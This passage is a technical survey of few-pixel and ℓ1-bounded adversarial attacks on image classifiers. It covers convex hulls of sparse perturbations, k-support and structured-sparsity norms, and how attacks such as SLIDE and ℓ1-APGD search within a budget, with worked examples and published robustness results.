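The same argument works for negative x, so no such function is larger than |x|. The count for a list of values is the sum of the counts for each value, and its envelope is the sum of their envelopes. The ℓ1 norm is therefore the convex envelope of ℓ0 on the unit ℓ∞ ball, where every value lies between −1 and 1.

The envelope depends on the limit on the values. Outside the unit ball, the ℓ1 norm can far exceed the count. For example, a list whose only non-zero entry is 50 has a count of 1 and an ℓ1 norm of 50. If the values may reach R, the envelope is the ℓ1 norm divided by R. With no limit, the envelope is zero everywhere and gives no information about the count.

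*Convex envelopes of complexity controlling penalties* also stresses this restriction, and derives the envelope by taking the conjugate twice. The conjugate of a function f at y is the largest value of xy − f(x) over all x. The conjugate of the count on [−1, 1] is 0 when |y| is at most 1 and |y| − 1 beyond that. The conjugate of this function is |x| again.

In an image, the box rarely leaves a value equal room to rise and fall. A value of 0.7 can rise by 0.3 or fall by 0.7. The Stanford University slides divide each rise by the room above and each fall by the room below, which gives a scaled change between 0 and 1. Moving from 0.7 to 0.85 then counts as 0.5, while an equally large fall to 0.55 counts as about 0.21.

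The slides also explain the relaxation with switches. Each value has a switch that is either off (0) or on (1). The value can change only if its switch is on, and the count is the number of switches that are on. The relaxation lets a switch be partly on, so a switch at 0.3 lets its value move up to 30% of the way to its limit. The smallest setting that permits a given change equals the scaled change, so an attacker can change a pixel partway and have it count as a fraction of a pixel.

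### The convex hull of the ℓ0 ball

Limiting the sum of the scaled changes to t gives a convex set that contains every t-pixel change. In November 2025, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen proved that, within the image box, it is also the smallest such set. For a grey image with n pixels,

convex hull = all images y in the box with s₁(y) + … + sₙ(y) ≤ t

where sᵢ(y) is the scaled change of pixel i. Without the box, the inequality describes a polytope, a solid with flat sides, which resembles a stretched ℓ1 ball. Along each axis it reaches t times as far as the box allows, so it usually extends further on one side of the original image than on the other.

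The polytope is an ordinary ℓ1 ball only when every pixel has the value 0.5, which is the centre of the box. Each pixel then has equal room to move up and down, and the ball has radius t/2. If every pixel is pure black or pure white, the hull is still the part of the box inside an ordinary ℓ1 ball, now of radius t, because each pixel can move in only one direction, by a full unit. Scanned digits come close to being purely black and white, but photographs generally do not.

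The first half of the proof shows that the ℓ0 ball lies inside a convex set. A t-pixel change has at most t non-zero scaled changes, each no larger than 1, so their sum is at most t. Every image in the ball therefore satisfies the inequality. The box and the polytope are both convex, so their overlap is a convex set that contains the ball.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen use extreme points to show that this overlap is no larger than necessary. An extreme point of a set is a point that is not the midpoint of two other points in the set. A closed, bounded convex set is the convex hull of its extreme points, so they only need to show that each extreme point changes at most t pixels.

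Suppose an extreme point y has a pixel that has moved only part of the way to the edge of the box. There are two cases:

- If the scaled changes add up to less than t, that pixel can move slightly further or slightly back without leaving the set. Then y is the midpoint of the two resulting images, so it is not an extreme point after all.
- If they add up to exactly t, a second pixel must also have moved part of the way, because t is a whole number and one fraction cannot complete it. Raising one scaled change slightly and lowering the other by the same amount keeps the sum at t, and so does the reverse. Again, y is a midpoint.

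At an extreme point, every scaled change is therefore 0 or 1. The scaled changes sum to at most t, so at most t pixels have changed.

The proof depends on t being a whole number. If t is 1.5, the count allows only one changed pixel, but the inequality also allows images in which one pixel moves all the way and another halfway, which are not averages of one-pixel changes. The theorem needs its own proof because a limit on a convex envelope doesn't always give the smallest convex set.

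### Colour images

For colour images, the scaled change of a pixel is the largest scaled change among its three channels. The hull again consists of the images in the box whose scaled pixel changes add up to at most t.

If a pixel changes from the colour (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) to (0.6, 0.6, 0.63), red rises by 0.4 out of a possible 0.8, or 50%. Green rises by 20% of its possible increase, and blue falls by 30% of its possible decrease. The pixel counts as 0.5, the largest of these fractions, so green and blue could each change by up to 50% of their possible amount without raising the count. An ordinary ℓ1 norm would instead add the changes in all three channels, giving 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.27 = 0.77.

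The hull of a colour image is therefore not an ordinary ℓ1 ball cut by the box, even when the image is at the centre. An ordinary ball allows large changes to one channel in many pixels. On an all-black image, an ℓ1 budget of 12 is enough to turn either four pixels white or 12 pixels fully red. Each red pixel has a scaled change of 1, so the image with 12 red pixels lies far outside the hull of the four-pixel changes.

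The extreme points also help explain why two earlier attacks, CornerSearch and Sparse-RS, try only eight colours for each pixel. At an extreme point of the hull, every channel of a changed pixel is 0 or 1, because a channel between those values could move slightly in either direction without leaving the hull. These eight colours are the only ones worth trying for a linear function, but a different colour may be the only one that works against a network.

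### Nearly equal volumes

The ℓ0 ball has no volume when t is smaller than the number of pixels, because its pieces are flat. The polytope and the hull do have volume, and Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen calculated both. As shares of the volume of the box, for n grey pixels, they are

polytope: tⁿ / n!

hull: (tⁿ / n!) · Σ (−1)^r · C(n, r) · (1 − r/t)ⁿ, summed over r from 0 to t − 1

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r pixels from n. Neither share depends on the original image.

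With three pixels and t = 2, the polytope has 8/6 = 4/3 times the volume of the box. The sum in the second formula is 1 − 3/8 = 5/8, so the hull fills 4/3 · 5/8 = 5/6 of the box. For an all-black image, the hull is the unit cube with a pyramid of volume 1/6 cut off at the corner (1, 1, 1). The polytope is the larger pyramid that extends from the black corner to 2 on each axis.

The polytope's volume is 60% larger than the hull's here, but the difference shrinks quickly as images grow. With 20 pixels and the same budget, the polytope is only about 0.002% larger than the hull, while the box is more than two trillion times as large. Judged by volume, the polytope looks like an excellent substitute for the hull and the box looks like a very poor one.

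### The lowest value of a linear function

Many proofs about networks require finding the lowest value that a linear function can take over the set of allowed images. That value depends on how far the set extends in one direction, so the set's volume is a poor predictor of it.

The calculation is simple for an ℓ0 ball, even though the set is not convex. For each pixel, we compute how far the function falls if that pixel moves to the more harmful end of its range, then subtract the t largest falls from the function's value at the original image. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen call this the top-t bound. They credit the idea to two groups who proposed it in 2020 for grey images with values from 0 to 1, and they extend it to any box and to colour images, where a pixel's fall is the sum over its channels.

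Their example is the function 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃ around the image (−0.3, 0, 0.65), where pixel values lie between −1 and 1 and at most two pixels may change. The function starts at 3.95. Lowering the first pixel to −1 reduces it by 1.4, raising the second to 1 reduces it by 3, and lowering the third to −1 reduces it by 11.55. Making the two largest reductions brings the function to 3.95 − 11.55 − 3 = −10.6.

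| Allowed set | Lowest value | Image that reaches it | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 ball, and its convex hull | −10.6 | (−0.3, 1, −1) | 9.55 |
| Ordinary ℓ1 ball of radius 2.95, cut by the box | −11.2 | (−0.6, 1, −1) | 12 |
| Whole box | −12 | (−1, 1, −1) | 12 |
| Polytope without the box | −19.15 | (−0.3, 0, −2.65) | 9.95 |

The box bound subtracts all three falls. The polytope bound subtracts t times the largest one, here 2 · 11.55, because without the box the attacker can use the whole budget on the third pixel and push it to −2.65. Even with the smallest radius that covers every two-pixel change, the ordinary ball gives a looser bound than the hull because its lowest point changes all three pixels.

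The polytope extends beyond the hull at its tips, where one pixel has moved past the edge of the box. A pixel with room to move both up and down has two tips, which together form a copy of the polytope shrunk by the factor (t − 1)/t in every direction. They therefore hold ((t − 1)/t)ⁿ of its volume. With t = 2, that is an eighth for three pixels but less than a millionth for 20. But the tips stay the same length however many pixels the image has, so a function that depends on only one pixel can fall t times as far over the polytope as over the hull.

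The polytope sometimes gives a tighter upper bound than the box. In the table, the polytope's bound is 9.95 and the box's is 12, while the true value is 9.55. The polytope's bound is tight when many pixels have similar effects and loose when one dominates. But in tests on networks with budgets of five or six pixels, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen could prove robustness more often with the box than with the polytope, even though the box's volume is enormous.

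### From linear functions to networks

The top-t bound gives the same result for the ℓ0 ball and its hull because a linear function has the same minimum over both. Every image in the hull is a weighted average of images in the ball. A linear function's value at that average is the same weighted average of its values at those images, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them.

A linear classifier that is correct on the whole ℓ0 ball is also correct on the ball's convex hull, even when there are many classes. It is correct where the true class's score exceeds every other score, and these conditions together define a convex region. If that region contains the ℓ0 ball, it must also contain the hull, because the hull is the smallest convex set containing the ball. The same argument works for any classifier whose region of correct answers is convex.

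Robustness on the convex hull implies robustness to few-pixel changes, because the hull contains them all. But the set of inputs a neural network classifies correctly generally isn't convex, so the network can withstand every few-pixel change and still misclassify other points in the hull.

A two-pixel example shows that a classifier can be correct on every allowed sparse change and still be wrong elsewhere in their convex hull. Let the original image be (0, 0) in the box [0,1]², allow one pixel to change (t = 1), and suppose the classifier is wrong exactly when min(x₁, x₂) > 0.25. Any one-pixel change leaves the other pixel at 0, so the minimum is still 0 and the classifier is correct. The convex hull of these images is the triangle x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 within the box. It contains (0.5, 0.5), where the minimum is 0.5 and the classifier is wrong. The classifier is wrong on a quarter of the triangle's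 area.

This is not an exotic classifier. For values between 0 and 1,

min(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

so a network with two ReLU units computes it exactly. The wrong image is the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1), which the classifier labels correctly. An error inside the hull therefore doesn't imply an error at any of the images that it averages.

On larger images, the images added by the convex hull include ones with faint changes to the whole picture. With a 20-pixel budget, the hull for a CIFAR-10 image contains every image in which each value has moved by at most 20/1,024, or about 2%, of the distance to the end of its range. For a mid-grey image, this is about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps, applied to all 3,072 values at once. A network that resists changes to 20 pixels might still misclassify an image changed in this way.

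A proof of robustness on the hull therefore also proves few-pixel robustness. An adversarial image found in the hull counts as a few-pixel success only if it differs from the original in at most t pixels. If the proof fails and the tester finds no such image, the classifier may or may not be robust to few-pixel attacks.

### Why compressed sensing gives no guarantee here

The ℓ1 norm is known for finding sparse answers partly because of compressed sensing, which reconstructs a signal from fewer measurements than the signal has values. Suppose a signal x has n values, at most k of them non-zero, and a device records m numbers y = Ax, where A is a known matrix. The method picks the signal with the smallest ℓ1 norm among those that fit the measurements.

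The Stanford University slides summarise the main guarantee, due to Candès, Donoho, Romberg, Tao and others. For certain random matrices, the method recovers the signal exactly with overwhelming probability if m is at least C · k · log n for some constant C. These include matrices with independent entries drawn from a normal distribution, and matrices that record the signal's Fourier transform at randomly chosen frequencies. One example reconstructs a signal with 1,000 values, 30 of them non-zero, from 200 noisy measurements.

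It would be convenient if the smallest ℓ1 change that fools a classifier were also the one with the fewest pixels. The guarantee doesn't show this, for three reasons:

- Compressed sensing looks for one particular sparse signal. Many different changes may fool a classifier, and the attacker needs only one.
- An attack provides far too few equations. It has to satisfy a single inequality, a negative margin. Even fixing all ten class scores on CIFAR-10 would give ten equations for 3,072 values. The logarithm of 3,072 is about 8, so with C = 1 this would barely be enough for one changed value.
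- A network is not linear, and training determines its weights, so nothing makes its gradients behave like the random matrices in the theorem.

The conclusion can fail even for a linear classifier, because the image box limits how far each pixel can change. Suppose the margin is 1.5 and two grey pixels can lower it. Pixel A lowers it by 3 per unit but can change by only 0.2. Pixel B lowers it by 2 per unit and can change by 0.9. Changing B alone by 0.75 brings the margin to zero. The smallest ℓ1 change instead uses both pixels, moving A by 0.2 and B by 0.45 for a total of 0.65. Dividing each pixel's change by the most it can change corrects this, because B alone then comes to about 0.83 and the pair to 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

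With many linear conditions, minimising the ℓ1 norm can leave many more non-zero entries than necessary. The slides give an example with 50 values and 100 linear inequalities, where the ℓ1 solution has 44 non-zero entries and the sparsest solution has 32. Repeating the minimisation with larger penalties on small entries reduces the 44 to 36.

### Limiting the ℓ2 size as well

The tightest convex relaxation doesn't always give good results in statistics either. Argyriou, Foygel and Srebro (2012), in *Sparse Prediction with the k-Support Norm*, consider learning a linear predictor with d weights, at most k of them non-zero. If each weight is at most 1 in absolute value, replacing the limit on non-zero weights with ‖w‖₁ ≤ k raises the number of training examples needed from the order of k log d to k² log d. The extra factor of k disappears if the fixed limit applies to the ℓ2 norm of the weights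 instead of to each weight.

They therefore looked for the convex hull of a different set, the lists with at most k non-zero entries and an ℓ2 norm of at most 1. This hull is the unit ball of a new norm they named the k-support norm, which equals the ℓ1 norm when k is 1 and the ℓ2 norm when k is d. For few-pixel attacks, it describes a threat model that limits both the number of changed values and the ℓ2 size of the change. It doesn't account for the image box, so it fits best when the changes are too small to reach the box's edge.

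To compute the norm, sort the entries by absolute size, |w|₁ ≥ |w|₂ ≥ … ≥ |w|_d. Then keep the largest ones separate and pool the rest:

‖w‖² = Σ_{i < k−r} |w|ᵢ² + (1/(r + 1)) · ( Σ_{i ≥ k−r} |w|ᵢ )²

Here r is the only integer from 0 to k − 1 for which the pooled sum divided by r + 1 is at least as large as every pooled entry and smaller than every separate entry. For k = 2 and w = (0.8, 0.4, 0.2), r is 0 and the norm is √(0.8² + (0.4 + 0.2)²) = 1, so w lies on the surface of the hull. We can also write w as ⅔(0.8, 0.6, 0) + ⅓(0.8, 0, 0.6), a weighted average of two vectors of Euclidean length 1, each with two nonzero entries.

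A simpler relaxation, the elastic net, limits the ℓ1 norm to √k and the ℓ2 norm to 1. This set is slightly larger than the hull. For k = 2, it contains (0.8, 0.4, 0.21), which lies outside the hull because its k-support norm, 1.006, exceeds 1. Argyriou and colleagues proved that the elastic-net and k-support norms always differ by less than a factor of √2, so the elastic net is a reasonable approximation to the hull.

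Within this set, a linear function can fall by at most the ℓ2 norm of its k largest weights in absolute value. For the weights (2, −3, 7) and k = 2, that is √(49 + 9) ≈ 7.62. The bound would be 7.87 over the full ℓ2 ball and 9.90 over an ℓ1 ball of radius √2.

Statisticians still use the norm. *Relax-and-Sparsify Approximation Algorithms for Sparse Ridge Regression (2026)* uses the norm's square as the convex relaxation for choosing a limited number of variables in a regression.

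### Counting groups of pixels

Some threat models count whole rows, columns or small patches instead of single pixels. Bach (2010), in *Structured sparsity-inducing norms through submodular functions*, found the convex envelope for a large family of such counts. Let F(A) be the cost of changing the values in a set A. The cost must never fall when A grows, and it must be submodular, which means that adding a value to a larger set never costs more than adding it to a smaller one. On the unit ℓ∞ ball, the envelope is then

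Ω(w) = Σᵢ |w|ᵢ · (increase in F when value i joins the larger ones)

where the values join in order of size, largest first. If F counts single values, every increase is 1 and Ω is the ℓ1 norm.

If F counts groups that don't overlap, Ω is the sum of the largest change in each group. For example, if each group is the three channels of a pixel, and one pixel changes by (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) and another by (0.4, 0, 0), then Ω is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. The 0.2 and 0.1 add nothing because F has already counted their pixel. The colour version of the hull uses the same rule, but with scaling for unequal room.

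When groups overlap, we can count either the groups that a change touches or the fewest groups needed to cover it. A single pixel in the interior of a picture touches nine 3 × 3 patches, but one patch covers it. Bach's formula gives the envelope for the first count, but a limit on the number of stickers corresponds to the second.

Zhong and Liu define patch attacks by the second count but write its envelope with Bach's formula. That is incorrect when patches overlap, because the smallest number of covering groups is not submodular in general. For example, with three pixels in a row and the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the formula gives 1 for both (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) but 1.5 for their midpoint (0.5, 1, 0.5), where a convex function could give at most 1. Their attack is unaffected because it limits the number of selected patches directly, without using the envelope.

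*Convex Relaxation for Combinatorial Penalties (2012)* gives a suitable relaxation for the covering count. Its value is the smallest total penalty over all ways to split a change into parts that each fit inside one group. When the limit is on the largest value, each part's penalty is its largest change. In the example, (0.5, 1, 0.5) splits into (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.5), for a total penalty of 1.

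This relaxation lets fractions of groups cover a change, so its value can be lower than the true count. If three groups each contain a different pair of three pixels, half of each group covers every pixel once. The relaxation's value is then 1.5 for a full change to all three pixels, although covering them takes two whole groups. *Combinatorial Penalties (2017)* traces such gaps to the requirement that the penalty double whenever the change doubles. Without that requirement, a convex relaxation can match the count on full-size changes if the count never falls as more pixels change.

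Some natural counts fall when another pixel changes. For example, the number of separate spots drops from two to one when the new pixel fills the gap between them. The change (1, 0, 1) has two spots, but it is the midpoint of (1, 0.01, 1) and (1, −0.01, 1), which have one each. A convex function that never exceeds the count is therefore at most 1 at (1, 0, 1), so no convex relaxation is exact for this threat model.

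### Converting a pixel budget into an ℓ1 budget

Published ℓ1 tests generally use the ordinary norm, without scaling or grouping. To compare such a test with a pixel budget, a tester has to know how large an ordinary ℓ1 ball must be to contain every change the budget allows.

When each of a colour pixel's three channels takes values between 0 and 1, changing the pixel adds at most 3 to the ℓ1 distance from the original image. An ℓ1 budget of 3t therefore covers every t-pixel change. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of ε = 12 covers all changes to four pixels, but changing 20 pixels can require a budget of up to 60.

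For a particular image, the required budget ε may be smaller. Each channel value can change by at most the larger of its distances to 0 and 1, which is at least 0.5. Adding these maximum changes over a pixel's three channels gives the largest possible change for that pixel, between 1.5 and 3. The smallest sufficient ε is the sum of the t largest pixel totals.

| Pixels | ε needed if every value is 0.5 | ε that is enough for any image |
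|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 8 | 12 | 24 |
| 20 | 30 | 60 |

If the threat model counts individual channel values instead of pixels, an ℓ1 budget of t covers every change to t values. For example, ε = 12 covers any change to 12 values.

An ℓ1 budget of ε = 12 covers all four-pixel changes, but it also allows each of the image's 3,072 values to change by 12/3,072, which is just under one brightness step. A proof of robustness at ε = 12 therefore proves robustness to four-pixel changes, but an error found at ε = 12 may involve far more than four pixels.

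The most effective change against a linear function within an ℓ1 budget of ε = 12 alters more than 12 values on average. Croce and Hein considered random images whose values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The best change moves the values with the largest weights to the edge of the box, one after another, until the budget runs out. A value can move 0.5 on average before it reaches the edge, so a budget of 12 allows about 24 full moves. For this budget, they proved that the average number of changed values is at least 18.5, and found numerically that it exceeds 2ε, or 24. Those values may lie in 24 different pixels.

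The mismatch affects how to read published comparisons. Zhong and Liu tested two CIFAR-10 classifiers trained for ε = 12 against 20-pixel changes, and measured robust accuracies of 16.9% and 16.8%. The ℓ1 norm of a 20-pixel change can reach five times the training budget. The low scores show that the classifiers are vulnerable to 20-pixel changes, but not how well ℓ1 training protects against four-pixel changes, which the budget fully covers.

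## Attacks within an ℓ1 budget and how sparse they are

An ℓ1 budget allows either a few large changes or many small ones, so the sparsity of an ℓ1 attack depends on the search method and the classifier. The main methods all favour sparse changes to some degree, but in recent measurements successful attacks often altered dozens or hundreds of values.

### Elastic-net attacks, SparseFool and SLIDE

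Chen and colleagues introduced the elastic-net attack in 2018. It looks for the altered image with the lowest value of

c · max(margin, 0) + β · ‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

The margin term disappears once the classifier is wrong, and the two norms keep the change small. Each iteration takes a gradient step on the margin and ℓ2 terms, then resets every value that differs from the original by β or less and moves the others towards the original by β. With β = 0.01, a change of 0.008 disappears and a change of 0.30 becomes 0.29. An outer search adjusts the weight c over nine rounds by default. The attack has no fixed budget, so a tester counts a success only if the ℓ1 norm of the final change is at most ε.

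SparseFool, which Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard published in 2019, finds a nearby point on the decision boundary and approximates the boundary there with a flat surface. It then looks for the smallest ℓ1 change that reaches this surface without leaving the image box. Because the surface is flat, SparseFool can do this by changing the value with the largest weight until the image reaches the surface or the value reaches the edge of the box, then moving to the next largest if necessary. If the classifier still labels the new image correctly, SparseFool repeats the process from that image.

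SparseFool changes few pixels when a few large weights dominate, but it doesn't enforce a pixel budget. Zhong and Liu report that its success drops drastically when they cut its changes down to a fixed number of pixels.

In projected gradient descent under an ℓ1 budget, the textbook step moves only the value with the largest gradient, which makes slow progress. Tramèr and Boneh's *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) introduced the Sparse ℓ1-Descent Attack (SLIDE), which moves a fixed share of the values, usually 1% (31 values of a CIFAR-10 image), by equal amounts. This worked significantly better than moving one value at a time. A Frank-Wolfe attack, which averages its steps instead of projecting, performed poorly, perhaps because it gives too much weight to its first steps.

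### Projecting onto the ball and the box together

A valid image within an ℓ1 budget has to lie in both the ℓ1 ball and the image box. SLIDE projects onto the ball and then clips to the box, which gives a valid image but often not the nearest one. Croce and Hein derived the exact projection onto the intersection for their attack, ℓ1-APGD.

Let dᵢ be the distance that value i has moved from the original, and rᵢ the room it has in that direction before it reaches the edge of the box. The exact projection keeps the direction of each change and sets its size to

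min( max(dᵢ − λ, 0), rᵢ )

If the changes fit the budget after clipping to the box, λ is 0. Otherwise, λ is the number that makes their absolute values add up to ε. Finding λ by sorting the distances takes about as long as projecting onto the ℓ1 ball alone.

Suppose an image has two values, (0.9, 0.5), a gradient step proposes (1.5, 0.7), and ε is 0.5:

| | First value | Second value | ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
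| Proposed change | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Room upwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | |
| Exact projection | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Projection onto the ball | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| The same, then clipped | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The box limits the first change to 0.1, so the total is only 0.3, which is within the budget. Projecting onto the ball first reduces each change by 0.15. Clipping then reduces the first change by another 0.35 but doesn't restore any of the second. With a budget of 0.2, the exact projection gives changes of (0.1, 0.1), whereas projecting and then clipping gives (0.1, 0), which leaves the second value unchanged.

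Croce and Hein proved that the clipped result is never further from the original in ℓ1 distance than the exact projection, and is usually closer when the ball projection leaves the box. In simulations with steps that changed fewer than 50 values, the exact projection used the full budget, while the clipped result used much less. SLIDE takes such steps, so it has difficulty reaching large parts of the allowed set. Replacing its projection with the exact one made the attack slightly stronger.

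### Why the best step changes about 25 values

For a linear function, changing the input value with the largest gradient has the most effect per unit of ℓ1 budget. Without the box constraint, the best step therefore uses the entire budget on that value. With ε = 12, it would change one value by 12, although no value in an image can change by more than 1.

With the box, the best step changes one value after another, each as far as the box allows, until the budget runs out. On a random image, this changes more than 2ε values on average, because the last value usually has more room than the remaining budget can fill, by a third of a unit on average. For ε = 12, the changed values therefore have a total room of 12⅓ on average. At an average room of 0.5 per value, that takes 12⅓ / 0.5 ≈ 24.67 values.

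Croce and Hein report the same average and also give a simpler lower bound. Their formal statement gives it as (⌊3ε⌋ + 1)/2, where the brackets round down to a whole number, but the text after it has a minus in place of the plus. The proof supports the plus. The average equals the sum, over m = 0, 1, 2 and so on, of the probability that m values together have at most 12 units of room. For m from 0 to 12 this is certain, which contributes 13. For m from 13 to 24 the probability is at least one half, which contributes at least 6. The average is therefore at least 19, slightly above the 18.5 from the formula with the plus. The formula with the minus gives 17.5, a correct but weaker bound.

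This calculation helps to justify SLIDE's 31 values, but it concerns a single step against a linear function. An attack takes many steps, and each step can change different values depending on the gradient, so the final image may contain many more changes.

### How ℓ1-APGD searches

The best number of values to move in each step depends on the image, the gradient and the number of iterations available. On an ℓ2-trained ResNet-50, SLIDE left 35.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly classified when each step moved 1% of the values, compared with 49.6% when it moved 0.1% and 67.4% when it moved 10%. For three of the 12 classifiers that Croce and Hein tested, moving 3% worked better than moving 1%.

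ℓ1-APGD therefore adjusts the number during the attack:

1. Select the k values with the largest gradients and move them by equal amounts that add up to the step length η. At the start, k is a fifth of all values and η equals ε.
2. Project the result exactly onto the ball and the box, and remember the image with the highest loss so far.
3. After every 4% of the iterations, set k to two thirds of the number of values changed in that best image.
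4. If k has fallen by more than 5%, set η back to ε and restart from the best image. Otherwise divide η by 1.5, but never go below ε/10.

For CIFAR-10 and ε = 12, the first step moves 614 values by about 0.02 each, or five brightness levels. If the best image at a later check has 300 changed values, the next steps move 200. The attack searches broadly at first and then concentrates on fewer values. In the last iterations, its steps moved on the order of 2ε values on average, although the number varied between classifiers.

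The full version also shrinks the budget during the search. Images with the highest loss tend to lie on edges and corners of the allowed set, which are hard to reach from inside, but these images lie in the interior of a larger ball. The attack therefore spends the first 30% of its iterations with a budget of 3ε, the next 30% with 2ε and the last 40% with ε. Between phases it projects the current image into the smaller ball, so the final result meets the original budget.

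Croce and Hein compared search lengths on two classifiers, and on both, ℓ1-APGD with a single budget and 25 iterations did better than older PGD attacks with 100. ℓ1-APGD was only slightly slower than SLIDE, taking about 27 seconds compared with about 25 for 100 iterations on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

### ℓ1-AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined four attacks in a standard test called ℓ1-AutoAttack. Two are versions of ℓ1-APGD that use different losses and run five times for 100 iterations each. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest successful change towards each of nine wrong classes. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search that changes square patches and uses 5,000 queries.

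The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with ε = 12. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the model still classifies it correctly under each of the elastic-net attack, SLIDE and three other attacks outside the ensemble.

| Classifier trained with | Unaltered images | Elastic-net | SLIDE | ℓ1-AutoAttack | Five other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 changes, using ℓ1-APGD | 87.1% | 63.3% | 65.9% | 60.3% | 59.7% |
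| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes (MSD) | 82.1% | 50.1% | 51.7% | 46.5% | 46.8% |
| ℓ2 changes, ResNet-50 | 91.5% | 36.4% | 30.6% | 26.9% | 27.1% |
| ℓ∞ changes, ResNet-50 | 88.7% | 12.5% | 8.7% | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.4% | 34.4% | 22.5% | 16.9% | 20.2% |

ℓ1-AutoAttack matched or beat the five other attacks combined on eight of the 12 classifiers, with less than half the computation. It was slightly weaker on the classifier trained with ℓ1-APGD, which suggests that this classifier had adapted a little to that attack.

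The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, which makes its gradients misleading. The gradient attack ALMA left 75.0% of the images correctly classified, while Square Attack alone left 20.2%. The choice of attack can also greatly change a published result. Another classifier had a reported ℓ1 robust accuracy of 59.63%, but ℓ1-AutoAttack reduced it to 7.6%.

On ImageNet with an ℓ1 budget of ε = 60, the accuracy of an ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 fell from 56.6% to 40.5%, and that of an ℓ∞-trained one fell from 61.9% to 4.4%. None of these results measures how many pixels the successful attacks changed.

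### Dense changes that fit the budget

Croce and Hein describe ℓ1 perturbations as very sparse. Their calculation supports this for the ideal step, which changes fewer than 1% of the values, but they did not separately measure the sparsity of the final images.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, found that attack steps restricted to the largest gradients are strongly biased towards sparse changes. A classifier trained on such changes can learn to resist them but remain vulnerable to denser changes with the same ℓ1 norm. According to Zhong and Liu's summary of the result, ℓ1-AutoAttack fools these models with non-sparse changes that SLIDE cannot find. This fits an earlier observation by Croce and Hein, whose SLIDE-trained classifier still resisted SLIDE when its accuracy under ℓ1-APGD was close to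 0%.

SLIDE's results are therefore sparse partly because of its update rule. To a tester who used only SLIDE, the ℓ1 ball would seem to contain mostly sparse adversarial perturbations, because SLIDE rarely tries denser ones.

### Capping the change to each value

To test whether ℓ1 attacks need large changes to individual values, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the ℓ1 budget and capped the change to any single value at c. The cap narrows the box, so an exact projection still works. In the formula above, rᵢ becomes the smaller of c and the available room.

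The experiments covered three attacks, ℓ1-APGD, SLIDE and FMN-ℓ1, the last of which searches for the smallest successful change. Each attack ran on six classifiers without adversarial training, two each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, giving 18 settings. The ℓ1 budget was 4 on CIFAR and 20 on ImageNet. The cap chosen for each setting was the tightest of those tried, from 64/255 down to 2/255, that kept at least 95% of the attack's uncapped success.

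All 18 settings met this requirement with a cap of 32/255 or less, and the median cap was 8/255. The attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, while the median largest change fell by 80%. The 97% is partly a result of the selection rule, so how small the caps could be is more informative.

| Data and classifier | Attack | Cap | Uncapped success | Capped success | Fewest values that use the full budget |
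|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ℓ1-APGD | 16/255 | 96.04% | 92.65% | 64 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | SLIDE | 32/255 | 90.80% | 88.60% | 32 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | ℓ1-APGD | 2/255 | 97.38% | 98.26% | 510 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ℓ1-APGD | 4/255 | 89.03% | 84.99% | 1,275 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | SLIDE | 8/255 | 86.29% | 83.42% | 638 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | FMN-ℓ1 | 16/255 | 76.00% | 74.00% | 319 |

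The last column is the budget divided by the cap, rounded up. With a budget of 20 and a cap of 4/255, an attack that uses the whole budget must change at least 20 / (4/255) = 1,275 values, spread over at least 425 colour pixels. An attack that uses less of its budget could change fewer values, so Shirian and colleagues also measured how the changes were distributed.

Effective support is the square of an attack's ℓ1 norm divided by the square of its ℓ2 norm. If an attack changes 50 values by the same amount, its effective support is 50. If it changes one value by 1 and 100 others by 0.01, the ℓ1 norm is 2, the squared ℓ2 norm is 1.01, and the effective support is only about 4. The measure gives little weight to tiny changes and never exceeds the number of changed values.

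To make sure that the capped attacks weren't just making smaller changes overall, the researchers reran the uncapped attack on each successfully attacked image, using as its budget the ℓ1 norm of the capped change. The medians for ℓ1-APGD were:

| | Largest change, capped | Largest change, uncapped | Effective support, capped | Effective support, uncapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.063 | 0.306 | 90.2 | 37.2 |
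| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.016 | 0.457 | 1,769.5 | 215.2 |

The uncapped results are the most relevant to few-pixel testing. On CIFAR-10, at least half of the uncapped changes altered 38 or more values, and therefore at least 13 pixels. The ℓ1 budget was at most 4, which is guaranteed to cover only one full pixel change. ℓ1-APGD therefore typically spread its budget over far more pixels than a few-pixel attack with a comparable budget could change.

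The capped attacks succeeded because they could redistribute the change. Clipping a finished uncapped attack to 16/255 reduced success on CIFAR-10 to 46.72% for ℓ1-APGD and 3.83% for FMN-ℓ1, whereas searching within the cap from the start gave 92.21% and 91.94%.

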